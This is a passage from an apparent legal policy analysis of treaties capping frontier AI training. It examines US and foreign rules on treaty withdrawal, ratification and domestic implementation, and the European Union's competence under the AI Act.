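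Other parties can respond to a serious breach by suspending or ending the treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, whereas a lawful withdrawal gives them no legal grounds for complaint. A government may both breach a treaty and withdraw from it. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* notes that in 2025 the United States failed to submit a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions while it was still a party to the UN climate convention. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2026.

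If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state can normally leave only with every party's consent, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement came close to overtaking its members. But that argument would be weak, because anyone negotiating a training cap today would foresee that danger. An AI treaty therefore needs its own withdrawal clause.

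### Who decides for the United States

The Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In 1798, on the brink of war with France, Congress passed a statute declaring that four French treaties no longer bound the United States. Throughout the nineteenth century, according to Mulligan, presidents and Congress treated the power to end treaties as shared. Congress often authorised or instructed the president to give notice of withdrawal, and sometimes approved a notice afterwards. Presidents began to act alone around 1900, and this became the norm during the twentieth century.

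In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can withdraw from a treaty alone. President Carter had decided to end a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising the government in Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. An appeals court ruled for Carter. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside and ordered the case dismissed, but no opinion had a majority. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues considered it a political question, since the Constitution gave no rule for ending treaties and both branches could defend themselves. Justice Powell thought the case premature because the Senate had not formally opposed the withdrawal. Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because presidents have the power to recognise foreign governments, which would not help a president leave an AI treaty.

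In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a similar suit by 32 House members over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. The judge held that the members had alleged an injury only to Congress as an institution, and that the issue was a political question.

Without a ruling from the courts, lawyers rely heavily on the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of the law. It accepts that a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute limits it. Just Security calls this the mainstream view.

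### The president's case and Congress's case

Supporters of presidential power point out that only the president can officially communicate with foreign governments, so only the president can give notice of withdrawal. They also argue that the power to end a treaty is similar to the president's powers to refuse to ratify a treaty after the Senate consents and to dismiss many officials whom the Senate has confirmed.

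Supporters of Congress reply that delivering a notice is different from deciding to send it, and that nineteenth-century presidents regularly delivered notices on Congress's instructions. The Constitution also makes treaties federal law, as it does statutes, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Thomas Jefferson concluded from the 1798 episode that only an act of the legislature could end a treaty.

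The comparison with statutes is imperfect, however, because Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, while a treaty always requires the president. The 1798 law is also the only one in which Congress ended a treaty directly, and it was part of a series of measures authorising limited hostilities against France.

Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement requires the same kind of approval as joining it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, explain that under this rule a president would need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a Senate-approved treaty. They find the theory compelling but note that no court has adopted it. The rule is much easier to defend if Congress can approve withdrawal by ordinary majorities. If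 a two-thirds Senate vote were the only way to leave, 34 senators could keep the country bound by an AI training cap that its main rival was violating.

When Congress has said nothing about withdrawal, the president today has the better argument for withdrawing without its approval, because Congress has accepted unilateral withdrawals for so long. The argument is weaker when a statute forbids withdrawal, since the president then acts at what Justice Jackson called the "lowest ebb" of presidential power.

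### Laws that restrict withdrawal

Congress tried to restrict the president's ability to withdraw from the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. A law passed in December 2019 required the president to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration notified the other parties in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the United States left that November.

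In September 2020, between the notice and the departure, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive authority over treaties and diplomacy. According to Mulligan, the executive branch had never before claimed that Congress had no power to restrict withdrawal. The opinion sets the executive branch's legal position but does not bind the courts.

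A law of December 2023 goes further, forbidding the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting or an act of Congress. It also bars federal spending to support an unauthorised withdrawal. Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, was one of its main sponsors as a senator. A president who accepted the 2020 opinion would probably consider this restriction unconstitutional too.

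Nevitt and Patel find it hard to imagine a court ruling on such a dispute. That may be too pessimistic, because *Goldwater* involved no statute restricting the withdrawal. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a case about passports, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a foreign affairs statute unlawfully intrudes on the president's powers. A plaintiff would still need standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Congress might also lose on the merits, as it did when the passport case returned to the Court in 2015.

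Congress could pass a law for an AI treaty like the one that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. China would be unwise to treat such a law as a guarantee, but a president who withdrew without that approval would have to defy a clear statute.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The order, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), cites his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but does not name a statute that gives him power to withdraw. For the UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law permits.

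The number makes the legal change look larger than it was. Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are not treaties or independent organisations, and many are informal forums or UN offices. The order was also only an instruction to officials, who still had to notify the organisations and treaty depositaries before the United States could formally leave.

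The most important treaty on the list was the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992 without opposition. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, effective 27 February 2027. The United States is therefore still a party in December 2026.

The United States had already left two other agreements in January 2026, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), after giving a year's notice for each. In a 1948 resolution, Congress authorised membership of the WHO and reserved a right to leave on one year's notice. The United Nations' *C.N.68.2025.TREATIES-IX.1 (Depositary Notification)* (2025) cites that resolution as the basis for the withdrawal date. Trump thus gave notice under a Senate-approved treaty,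 an executive agreement and an agreement authorised by Congress, without a new vote on any of them.

Legal experts told Inside Climate News that campaign groups would probably challenge the climate withdrawal in court (*As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether*), but nobody appears to have done so by early December. Koh said in E&E News that lawmakers could argue Trump was nullifying a legislative vote (*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*), but scholars expect standing to sue to be a serious obstacle.

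The withdrawal has come up in a different lawsuit, however, in which the Justice Department is suing New York over a law that makes energy producers pay for greenhouse gas emissions. According to E&E News' *DOJ*, New York argues that the government can no longer claim that the law conflicts with an American foreign policy of reducing emissions, while the department says that leaving the convention strengthens its case. If the United States left an AI treaty, California could similarly argue that its limits on AI companies no longer conflicted with federal policy.

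### Rejoining on an old vote

A later president could rejoin the climate convention 90 days after submitting the necessary document, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after a further filing. It is less clear whether the Senate would have to vote again. Just Security argues that the 1992 resolution of consent still authorises membership unless the Senate repeals it. Nevitt and Patel agree, because the resolution is not limited to one uninterrupted period of membership, but they accept that Congress could cancel it by law.

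Opponents could reply that the Senate in 1992 approved a single decision to join and did not give later presidents a permanent option to rejoin. The president could avoid the dispute by asking for a new vote in the Senate or in both houses. If a president relied on the 1992 vote and someone sued, courts might call rejoining a political question too, as Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist, told Inside Climate News.

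Rejoining a treaty under the Senate's original consent would work better for an AI treaty with many members than for one between only the United States and China. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, so a president could not revive it without China's agreement. The original consent would also cover only the text and conditions the Senate had approved, and after several years the treaty's training threshold might be far too high or too low.

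### Courts in Britain and South Africa

British and South African judges have been more willing to decide who may withdraw from a treaty. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government planned to give notice of withdrawal using its traditional powers over foreign affairs. Gina Miller challenged the plan, and in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled eight to three that the government needed an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that people had under domestic law through a 1972 statute, and ministers could not do that alone. Parliament passed a short act in March 2017, and the government gave notice that month.

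Under the ruling, British ministers can generally withdraw from a treaty without a vote in Parliament if doing so would not change domestic law.

In October 2016 the South African government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, without asking parliament. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, sued. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held the notice unconstitutional and ordered the government to revoke it, which it did in March. The judges reasoned that because the constitution required parliament's approval before the treaty could bind the country, the government also needed that approval to end the obligation. This reasoning resembles Koh's mirror image rule, whereas *Miller* depends on how withdrawal affects domestic law.

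### Which legal form is hardest to undo

| Form, from hardest to easiest to undo | Who can end the international commitment? | What remains in American law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or congressional-executive agreement with an implementing statute that restricts withdrawal | The president with Congress, unless the restriction is invalid | The statute, until Congress repeals it |
| The same, without a restriction on withdrawal | Probably the president alone | The statute, until Congress repeals it |
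| Self-executing treaty without a statute | Probably the president alone | Nothing once withdrawal takes effect |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Usually nothing |
| Non-binding instrument | The president alone, without notice | Only rules adopted under other laws |

Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements are generally more durable than treaties. The president can end the international commitment but cannot repeal the statute behind it. Congress can also use that statute to bar the president from withdrawing until another statute is passed. It probably cannot make withdrawal depend on a congressional vote that the president cannot veto, because the Supreme Court rejected such votes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

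For a training cap, the advantage of an agreement approved by statute over a treaty is smaller than Hathaway suggests, since the cap would need a statute in either case. The wording of the statute matters more than the type of agreement. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) without Congress, partly because the statute approving it did not restrict withdrawal. Critics answered that Congress controls foreign commerce. No court decided the issue, because a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA.

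A statute that survives withdrawal could also leave American companies bound by the cap after China was free to ignore it. Congress might therefore make the cap lapse when the United States leaves the treaty. That would make the statute easier to pass, but it would let a president end both the treaty and the domestic cap with a single notice of withdrawal.

Some international duties can outlast membership. Withdrawal does not cancel obligations a state should already have met, such as paying overdue contributions. An AI treaty should state that inspectors must keep companies' secrets after their government leaves.

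### Four months' notice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four months, with withdrawal permitted only in extraordinary circumstances. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so it is short but not exceptional. New START required three months, its 1991 predecessor six, and the Paris Agreement twelve.

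Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement has enough chips to train at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest plan for building a gigawatt-scale centre was twelve months, but the fastest completed expansion of a frontier facility took about four months. With four months' notice, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The agreement would in any case end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it for another two years.

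This reasoning protects a member that wants to leave, but the remaining members are in danger if that country can exceed the training cap soon after it withdraws. A training cap lets companies keep large data centres for running existing models, so a departing country might not need to build new ones. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. If a country with such data centres withdrew, the other members would get little warning beyond the notice period.

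A departing government could use the notice period to prepare training data and test its code on smaller runs. Japan did something similar after giving notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. It spent the two years before the treaty ended designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice that size, and began construction in November 1937.

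A longer notice period gives the other parties more time to respond to a withdrawal, but it also gives a government that feels threatened a stronger reason to cheat before it can lawfully leave. A treaty could reduce this danger by continuing inspections until the last day of the notice period and releasing every other party from its cap when the withdrawal takes effect.

The length of the notice period also determines whether an American election can stop a withdrawal. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect. President Biden revoked Trump's first notice of withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office in January 2021. With twelve months' notice, a new president could reverse any withdrawal that the previous president began in the final year of the term. With four months' notice, a withdrawal announced before 20 September of an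 election year would take effect before the new president took office.

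## How treaties enter domestic law in other countries

An AI agreement that only the United States joined would achieve little, because developers could train their largest models elsewhere. Few other governments need anything like a two-thirds vote to join a treaty. Their difficulties usually come later, when they have to turn the treaty into a rule that companies must obey.

Lawyers traditionally divide countries into monist and dualist. *International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015) calls a country monist if a ratified treaty takes effect in domestic law without further legislation, even if parliament had to approve the treaty first. In a dualist country, the legislature must pass a statute before courts can apply the treaty.

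Few countries are purely monist or dualist. American courts apply self-executing treaty provisions directly and leave the rest for Congress to implement. India is officially dualist, but in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997) its Supreme Court relied on a UN convention on discrimination against women to write binding rules on sexual harassment at work, because parliament had passed none. Sharma and Angra (2023) argue in an Indian law review that what courts do often differs from what constitutions say, and they prefer to place countries on a spectrum between monism and dualism.

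In Verdier and Versteeg's data, which cover 101 countries from 1815 to 2013, countries became more likely over time to give treaties direct effect, but also required parliament's prior approval for more kinds of treaty. Where treaties have direct effect, parliament gets no vote after ratification, so it has good reason to demand one before.

| Country | Who approves an important treaty | Majority | Statute needed before courts apply it? |
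|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government, unless the House of Commons objects | No vote needed | Yes |
| Canada | The federal government | No vote needed | Yes, federal or provincial |
| Australia | The federal government | No vote needed | Yes |
| India | The national government | No vote needed | Yes, if it changes people's rights or duties |
| Netherlands | Both houses of parliament | Simple, or two-thirds if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | Not if the provision is precise enough |
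| France | Parliament | Simple | Not if the provision is precise enough |
| Japan | Parliament, with the lower house prevailing | Simple | Not in principle |
| South Korea | The National Assembly | Simple | Not in principle |
| Germany | Parliament, by statute | Usually simple | The approving statute also makes the treaty domestic law |
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | More than half of all members | Unsettled, but usually yes for public regulation |

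### Countries that need a statute

The British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must lay a signed treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and may then ratify it if neither house has objected. According to UK Parliament's procedural guide *Treaty*, if only the House of Lords objects, ministers can ratify once they have published their reasons. If the House of Commons objects, publishing those reasons starts another 21 days, during which it can object again.

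The Commons could therefore block a treaty indefinitely, but ministers control most of the Commons timetable. Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties, complained in March 2026 that governments tend to refuse time for the necessary debate. He called the power to delay "more theoretical than real", according to Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the government ratified it three months later.

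Ministers can also avoid the procedure by choosing a non-binding instrument, and they decide when the 21 days begin. Britain signed a convention against match-fixing in sport in December 2018 but did not lay it before Parliament until June 2026 (UK Government, 2026).

Parliament has more control over the implementing statute. In a 1989 case about the debts of the International Tin Council, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that ministers cannot change people's rights by making a treaty. *Miller* relied on the same principle. Governments argue that Parliament can examine a treaty when it debates the statute. Goldsmith answers that the policy is fixed by then and that the bill often covers only part of the treaty. The government's argument is stronger than usual for a training cap, because private companies would not have to obey the cap until Parliament legislated.

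Canada and Australia give their parliaments even less formal power over ratification. Since 2008, Canadian governments have put treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, but as a policy rather than a legal requirement. Australian governments normally allow 15 or 20 sitting days, and a parliamentary committee reports on each treaty. Neither country legally requires a parliamentary vote before ratification, though both need a statute to impose a treaty's rules on companies.

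India's national government also ratifies treaties without a parliamentary vote. In *Jolly George Verghese v. Bank of Cochin* (1980), the Supreme Court confirmed that a treaty does not automatically become part of Indian law. *Vishaka* suggests that Indian judges might use an AI treaty to fill a gap in the law, but they would be much less likely to create a licensing system for data centres.

### Countries where a treaty can become law directly

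The Dutch constitution gives treaties unusual force. Article 91 requires parliament's approval, which is automatic unless, within 30 days, either house or a fifth of the members of one house asks for a vote. If the treaty conflicts with the constitution, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. Article 92 allows the state to give legislative, executive and judicial powers to international institutions. Under Articles 93 and 94, treaty provisions and international decisions that can bind everyone take effect on publication and override conflicting Dutch statutes.

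A dispute about smoking shows that Dutch courts can overrule the government by applying a treaty directly. In 2011 the government exempted small bars without staff from its smoking ban. A campaign group sued under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which obliges each party to adopt measures against smoke in indoor public places. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this duty was precise enough to apply directly, so the exemption was unlawful. In *Medellín*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court had read a treaty promise as one for governments rather than courts to carry out.

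Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament before the president can ratify certain treaties, including those that change statutory rules or commit public money, so a training cap would qualify. Article 55 ranks a ratified and published treaty above statutes, provided that the other party applies it. A French developer could use this condition to argue in court that France need not apply a cap that China was breaking.

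In Japan, the cabinet makes treaties with the approval of the Diet, the national parliament. Since 1974 the government has accepted that it needs this approval for agreements that require legislation or new spending, and for politically important ones that are subject to ratification. If the upper house does not act within 30 days, the lower house's decision stands. The 1960 security treaty with the United States passed this way amid huge protests.

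South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for treaties on subjects such as security, legislation and heavy public spending, and gives treaties the same force as statutes. In 2005 the Supreme Court used world trade rules to strike down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce in school meals. But the government can try to avoid the need for consent by choosing a different form of agreement. In November 2025 it promised $350 billion of investment in the United States through a memorandum it described as non-binding, and opposition lawmakers said they should have had a vote.

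In *The Duality of Direct Effect of International Law*, Nollkaemper (2014) writes that courts can use direct effect to protect people when national law fails them, but he finds that its conditions more often give courts a reason not to apply a treaty. Judges usually ask whether a provision is clear and complete enough to apply. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is clear, but a duty to control "dangerous" research would probably fail that test.

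A Dutch court might strike down an exemption for a national laboratory, as one did with an exemption for small bars, but it could not punish a company under the treaty alone. The Dutch constitution forbids punishing acts that were not offences under the law when they were committed, and other democracies have similar rules.

### Provinces, states and Länder

Canada has the strictest federal limit among these countries. In 1935 it ratified three international labour conventions, on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages, and the federal parliament passed statutes to carry them out. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, struck down the statutes in the *Labour Conventions* case (1937). Employment was mostly a provincial subject, and ratifying a treaty gave the federal parliament no additional power over it.

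If the US Supreme Court had followed this reasoning in *Missouri v. Holland*, Congress could not have relied on the treaty to protect migratory birds. Canada's federal government can make treaty commitments that only the provinces can carry out, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention makes Canada responsible if the provinces refuse.

A training cap would probably survive a constitutional challenge in Canada because the federal parliament has its own power over criminal law. Parliament implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention through a federal act. But in 2010 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down many federal controls on fertility clinics and related research because it considered them regulation of medicine, not criminal law. Quebec had not challenged the statute's outright bans, such as the one on human cloning. A ban on very large training runs is therefore less likely to be struck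 down than a detailed system for licensing research.

Australia's High Court took the opposite view in the *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983). Tasmania had begun a hydroelectric dam in a wilderness on the World Heritage List. The federal parliament passed a law to stop it, relying on its power over "external affairs" and on the World Heritage Convention. The court upheld the main ban four to three. Australia's parliament can therefore carry out a genuine treaty even on a subject that normally belongs to the states, as long as the statute is a reasonable way to do so. Article 253 of India's constitution expressly gives its parliament a similar power.

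In March 1957 Germany's constitutional court held that the Länder, the German states, did not have to follow the school provisions of a 1933 treaty with the Vatican, although the treaty still bound Germany. The federal government and the Länder addressed this problem that November in the Lindau Agreement, under which the federal government must seek the Länder's consent before Germany becomes bound by a treaty that affects a subject belonging exclusively to them. In practice it waits until all sixteen have consented.

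Germany's federal parliament can regulate business, so a cap on commercial AI training should not need the consent of the Länder (the German states). Limits on university research or police use of AI could need it, because the Länder run most universities and police forces. A single state could then delay Germany's ratification.

### How China approves a treaty

China's procedure has few points at which opponents could stop a treaty. Under the Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, National People's Congress Standing Committee, 1990), the State Council, China's central government, negotiates and concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full legislature between its annual meetings, decides whether to ratify important ones. The president then ratifies them in accordance with that decision.

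Article 7 lists the treaties that need the Standing Committee's approval, including political treaties, treaties that differ from Chinese statutes, and any treaty whose parties have agreed to require ratification. A training cap would almost certainly need that approval. Less important agreements need only the State Council's approval or, in some cases, registration after signature. An agreement to notify the United States of incidents could probably be concluded without the Standing Committee, unless its text required ratification.

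The Standing Committee needs the votes of more than half of all its members to make a decision. It rarely rejects anything the leadership wants, although an amendment to the highway law failed by one vote in April 1999. The committee usually meets about every two months. Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules standing committee session for late June* (2026) announced a session for 23 to 26 June, and NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) listed the next for 25 to 28 August.

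The committee can also meet at very short notice. On 2 February it announced an emergency session for 4 February, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2026). Treaties seldom take up much of its time. One October session approved two treaties on criminal cases, with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia, along with many other items (Global Times, 2025).

The same law requires withdrawal from a treaty to follow the procedure for joining it. On paper, this matches the "mirror image rule" that Harold Koh proposes for the United States and prevents a Chinese president from leaving an important treaty without the Standing Committee's approval. The rule protects treaties less than it would in the United States, because the Communist Party's leaders guide both the government and the committee.

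### Treaties in Chinese courts

China's constitution specifies who approves treaties but not what force they have in court. For decades lawyers relied on a 1986 statute, the General Principles of Civil Law, under which a treaty prevailed over conflicting civil law. The Civil Code replaced that statute in 2021 without repeating the rule. The Supreme People's Court partly filled the gap with an interpretation that took effect in January 2024, but only for civil and commercial cases with a foreign element.

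In China, a treaty could help a foreign company in a dispute over a sales contract, but it would not let a judge punish a Chinese developer for exceeding a training cap. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide trade cases against the government under Chinese law rather than apply World Trade Organization agreements directly. If a Chinese rule had more than one reasonable meaning, judges were to prefer the one that fitted the treaty. Courts would probably treat an AI cap the same way.

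China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the country to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but also provides that implementing them must not harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest. China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997, so it could not use this clause to excuse a breach. Inside China, though, an official who wanted to exempt a military laboratory from the cap could cite the clause, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to overrule him.

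### Can China commit more easily than the United States?

Procedurally, China can commit to a treaty more easily than the United States, where 34 senators can block one. The Chinese government can also restrict companies very quickly. In August 2021, regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week, with a notice that took effect two days later. China could begin limiting AI training runs through a State Council regulation, although creating new crimes would require a statute.

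But China can be slow to ratify treaties despite its simple procedure. It signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. China and the United States both signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it on the same day in April 1997. Nothing in China's procedure required such a long wait, so the cause of China's delay must have been political.

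China prepared its domestic rules better than the United States did. The State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the treaty, while Congress didn't pass its legislation until eighteen months after US ratification. This is China's most useful advantage for a training cap, because its companies could face enforceable limits from the first day.

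Other countries can rely less on that promise because China's courts are weak. If the Chinese government let a favoured company exceed the cap, a competitor could not count on a judge to stop it. China's Administrative Litigation Law also bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The leaders who approved the treaty could therefore stop applying it without repealing anything or explaining themselves in public.

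American courts offer a foreign partner more assurance than Chinese courts do, but the difference is smaller than it appears. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so they might not force a president to act against a company that broke the cap. The greater American advantage is openness, because Congress can hold hearings, employees can talk to reporters, and a formal exemption would probably become public. A government negotiating with China should therefore put more effort into inspections and chip monitoring than into the wording of China's implementing law.

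### The training cap in three countries

Suppose Britain, the Netherlands and China all sign a treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. In Britain, the 21 sitting days required before ratification would take about six weeks while Parliament is meeting, or around three months if the summer break intervenes. Passing a statute to implement the treaty would take longer, and British governments usually wait for the necessary legislation before they ratify. For example, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month.

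In an emergency, Britain could move much faster. In March 2020, the Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it, and the 2010 act lets ministers skip the 21 days in exceptional cases. But a government facing opposition from AI companies could easily need a year.

The Dutch parliament could approve the treaty tacitly if nobody demanded a vote within 30 days, but 30 of the 150 members of the lower house could demand one, and they surely would if the treaty imposed a cap. Approval would then require a statute. This can be slow. The European Union and its members signed a trade agreement with Canada in October 2016, but the Dutch lower house did not approve it until February 2020, by 72 votes to 69, and the upper house followed in July 2022. The Netherlands would also have to respect the Union's own powers over AI.

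China would need a decision by its leaders, a State Council review and a vote at the next Standing Committee session. The committee normally considers a new statute at three sessions, so any new criminal offences could add four months or more.

| Country | Where the cap would wait | Rough time from signature to a rule that binds companies | Time from signing to ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention |
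|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The implementing statute | 9 to 18 months | 40 months |
| Netherlands | Parliament's approval and a statute with penalties | 1 to 2 years | 29 months |
| China | The leadership's decision | 2 to 6 months after that decision | 51 months |

The estimates assume that each government wants the cap. The chemical weapons figures are a reason for caution, since the country with the simplest procedure was the slowest of the three. A treaty can avoid unequal delays by taking effect everywhere on the same date. China's treaty law provides for this in two-party treaties, which enter into force only after both sides have notified each other that their domestic procedures are complete. With a shared start date, however, the slowest country would delay everyone, and developers would have an incentive to finish large training runs before that date.

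Later changes to the cap, however, would take effect more easily in the Netherlands than in Britain if the Dutch courts considered the new cap precise enough. Article 93 could make an international body's decision binding on publication, without a new vote, though Dutch prosecutors would still need a statute that punished runs above the current cap. Britain would have to give ministers power to adopt a new cap by order. The United Nations Act 1946 does this for Security Council decisions, but courts read such powers narrowly. In *Ahmed v. HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down orders freezing terrorism suspects' assets because the general words of the 1946 act did not authorise such a serious interference with their rights. A British AI statute should therefore state explicitly that ministers may tighten the cap.

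### Do monist countries comply better?

The idea that countries keep their promises better when judges can enforce treaties without waiting for parliament is plausible but hard to test by comparing countries, because they differ in many other ways. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) covers 108 countries over almost two centuries and finds that most inherited their treaty rules from a European legal tradition, often through colonial rule. A simple comparison of monist and dualist countries would therefore also compare former French colonies with former British ones.

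*The Strength of Weak Review* (Lupu, Verdier and Versteeg, 2019) is the most direct test of the common view and gives it little support. It tests whether ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights reduced violations of the freedoms of speech, association and religion. It compares countries where courts can apply treaties directly with countries where courts interpret domestic statutes to fit treaties, a weaker power that many dualist systems also use.

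The weaker power, to reinterpret statutes, significantly strengthened the covenant's effect on all three freedoms. For religion and association, it strengthened that effect significantly more than direct effect did. Lupu and colleagues argue that this is because a judge who reinterprets a statute provokes less political opposition than one who sets it aside.

Formal approval by parliament is not a reliable sign of a credible promise either. Verdier and Versteeg found a correlation of only 0.06 between democracy and a requirement for parliament's prior approval, so authoritarian governments have such rules about as often as democracies do. Lupu, in *Replication data for*, a study of human rights agreements, raises the more useful question of whether the legislature contains people who can block the executive. China's Standing Committee meets the formal requirement but offers little independent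 opposition.

This evidence on compliance concerns human rights treaties, where the government is usually the violator and its victims have a reason to sue. Under a training cap, the initial violator would often be a company, and the people at risk might never learn about the training run. Courts' power to apply the treaty would matter less than whether an agency had inspectors and penalties, and whether the government was willing to use them.

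## The European Union's power to conclude AI treaties

The 27 members of the European Union (EU) have given it part of their power to make treaties. A Dutch government that wanted to join a treaty capping AI training would therefore first have to establish whether it could still do so alone. Depending on what the treaty covered, the proper party could be the EU, the Netherlands or both.

### Exclusive, shared and implied powers

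EU lawyers call the power to act in a field "competence", and the power to make agreements with outsiders "external competence". Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the two main treaties that serve as the Union's constitution, gives the Union exclusive competence in five fields, including trade policy. Member states may make agreements in those fields only with the Union's permission. In fields of shared competence, such as the internal market, the Union and its member states can both act, but member states can legislate only where the Union has not.

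The Union also has implied competence, a power to make treaties that follows from its internal powers. Article 216 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) allows the Union to conclude an agreement if the EU treaties or a binding Union act provide for it, if the Union needs it to achieve one of its objectives, or if it is likely to affect common rules. Article 3(2) makes this power exclusive in certain cases, and the important one for AI is an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

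That wording comes from a dispute over lorry drivers' working hours, which the European Community, the Union's predecessor, limited in 1969. The following year its six members agreed on a joint position for negotiating the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA), which covered the same subject and which they planned to join themselves. The Commission, the Community's executive, sued. In its *ERTA* judgment of 1971, the Court of Justice held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states may no longer make agreements with non-member countries that affect those rules. The Commission still lost, because the negotiations had begun before the 1969 rules and changing negotiators could have wrecked the talks.

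Member states that ignore this principle can end up with conflicting obligations. In 2002 the Court ruled that aviation agreements between seven member states and the United States intruded on exclusive Community powers. Under international law, the agreements still bound those states towards the United States.

### How the AI Act widened the Union's power

The AI Act of 2024 applies directly in every member state. It sets common rules for selling and using AI systems, with extra duties for developers of the most capable general models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in that group. Under the *ERTA* principle, these rules restrict what member states can promise to other countries.

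The European Commission relied on this argument when the Union prepared to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), it argued that the act and the convention covered the same people and activities and made the same exceptions for research, defence and national security, so only the Union should become a party. The overlap did not have to be complete, because the Court of Justice accepts exclusive competence if Union law already covers most of the area.

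Portugal disagreed, maintaining in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) that the convention involved shared powers, especially on matters the AI Act leaves out. It also pointed out that the convention's national security exception is incomplete, because governments relying on it must still respect international law. This second point is weak, since the clause refers to duties governments already have.

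Portugal's objection about gaps in the AI Act would be much stronger against a training cap. The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when developers do most of their training. Even for the convention, the final decision claimed only that the convention and the act coincide "to a large extent", and it also relied on other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. It left competence over future AI agreements to a case-by-case assessment. Institut Delors (2025), a think tank, describes this approach as settled case law.

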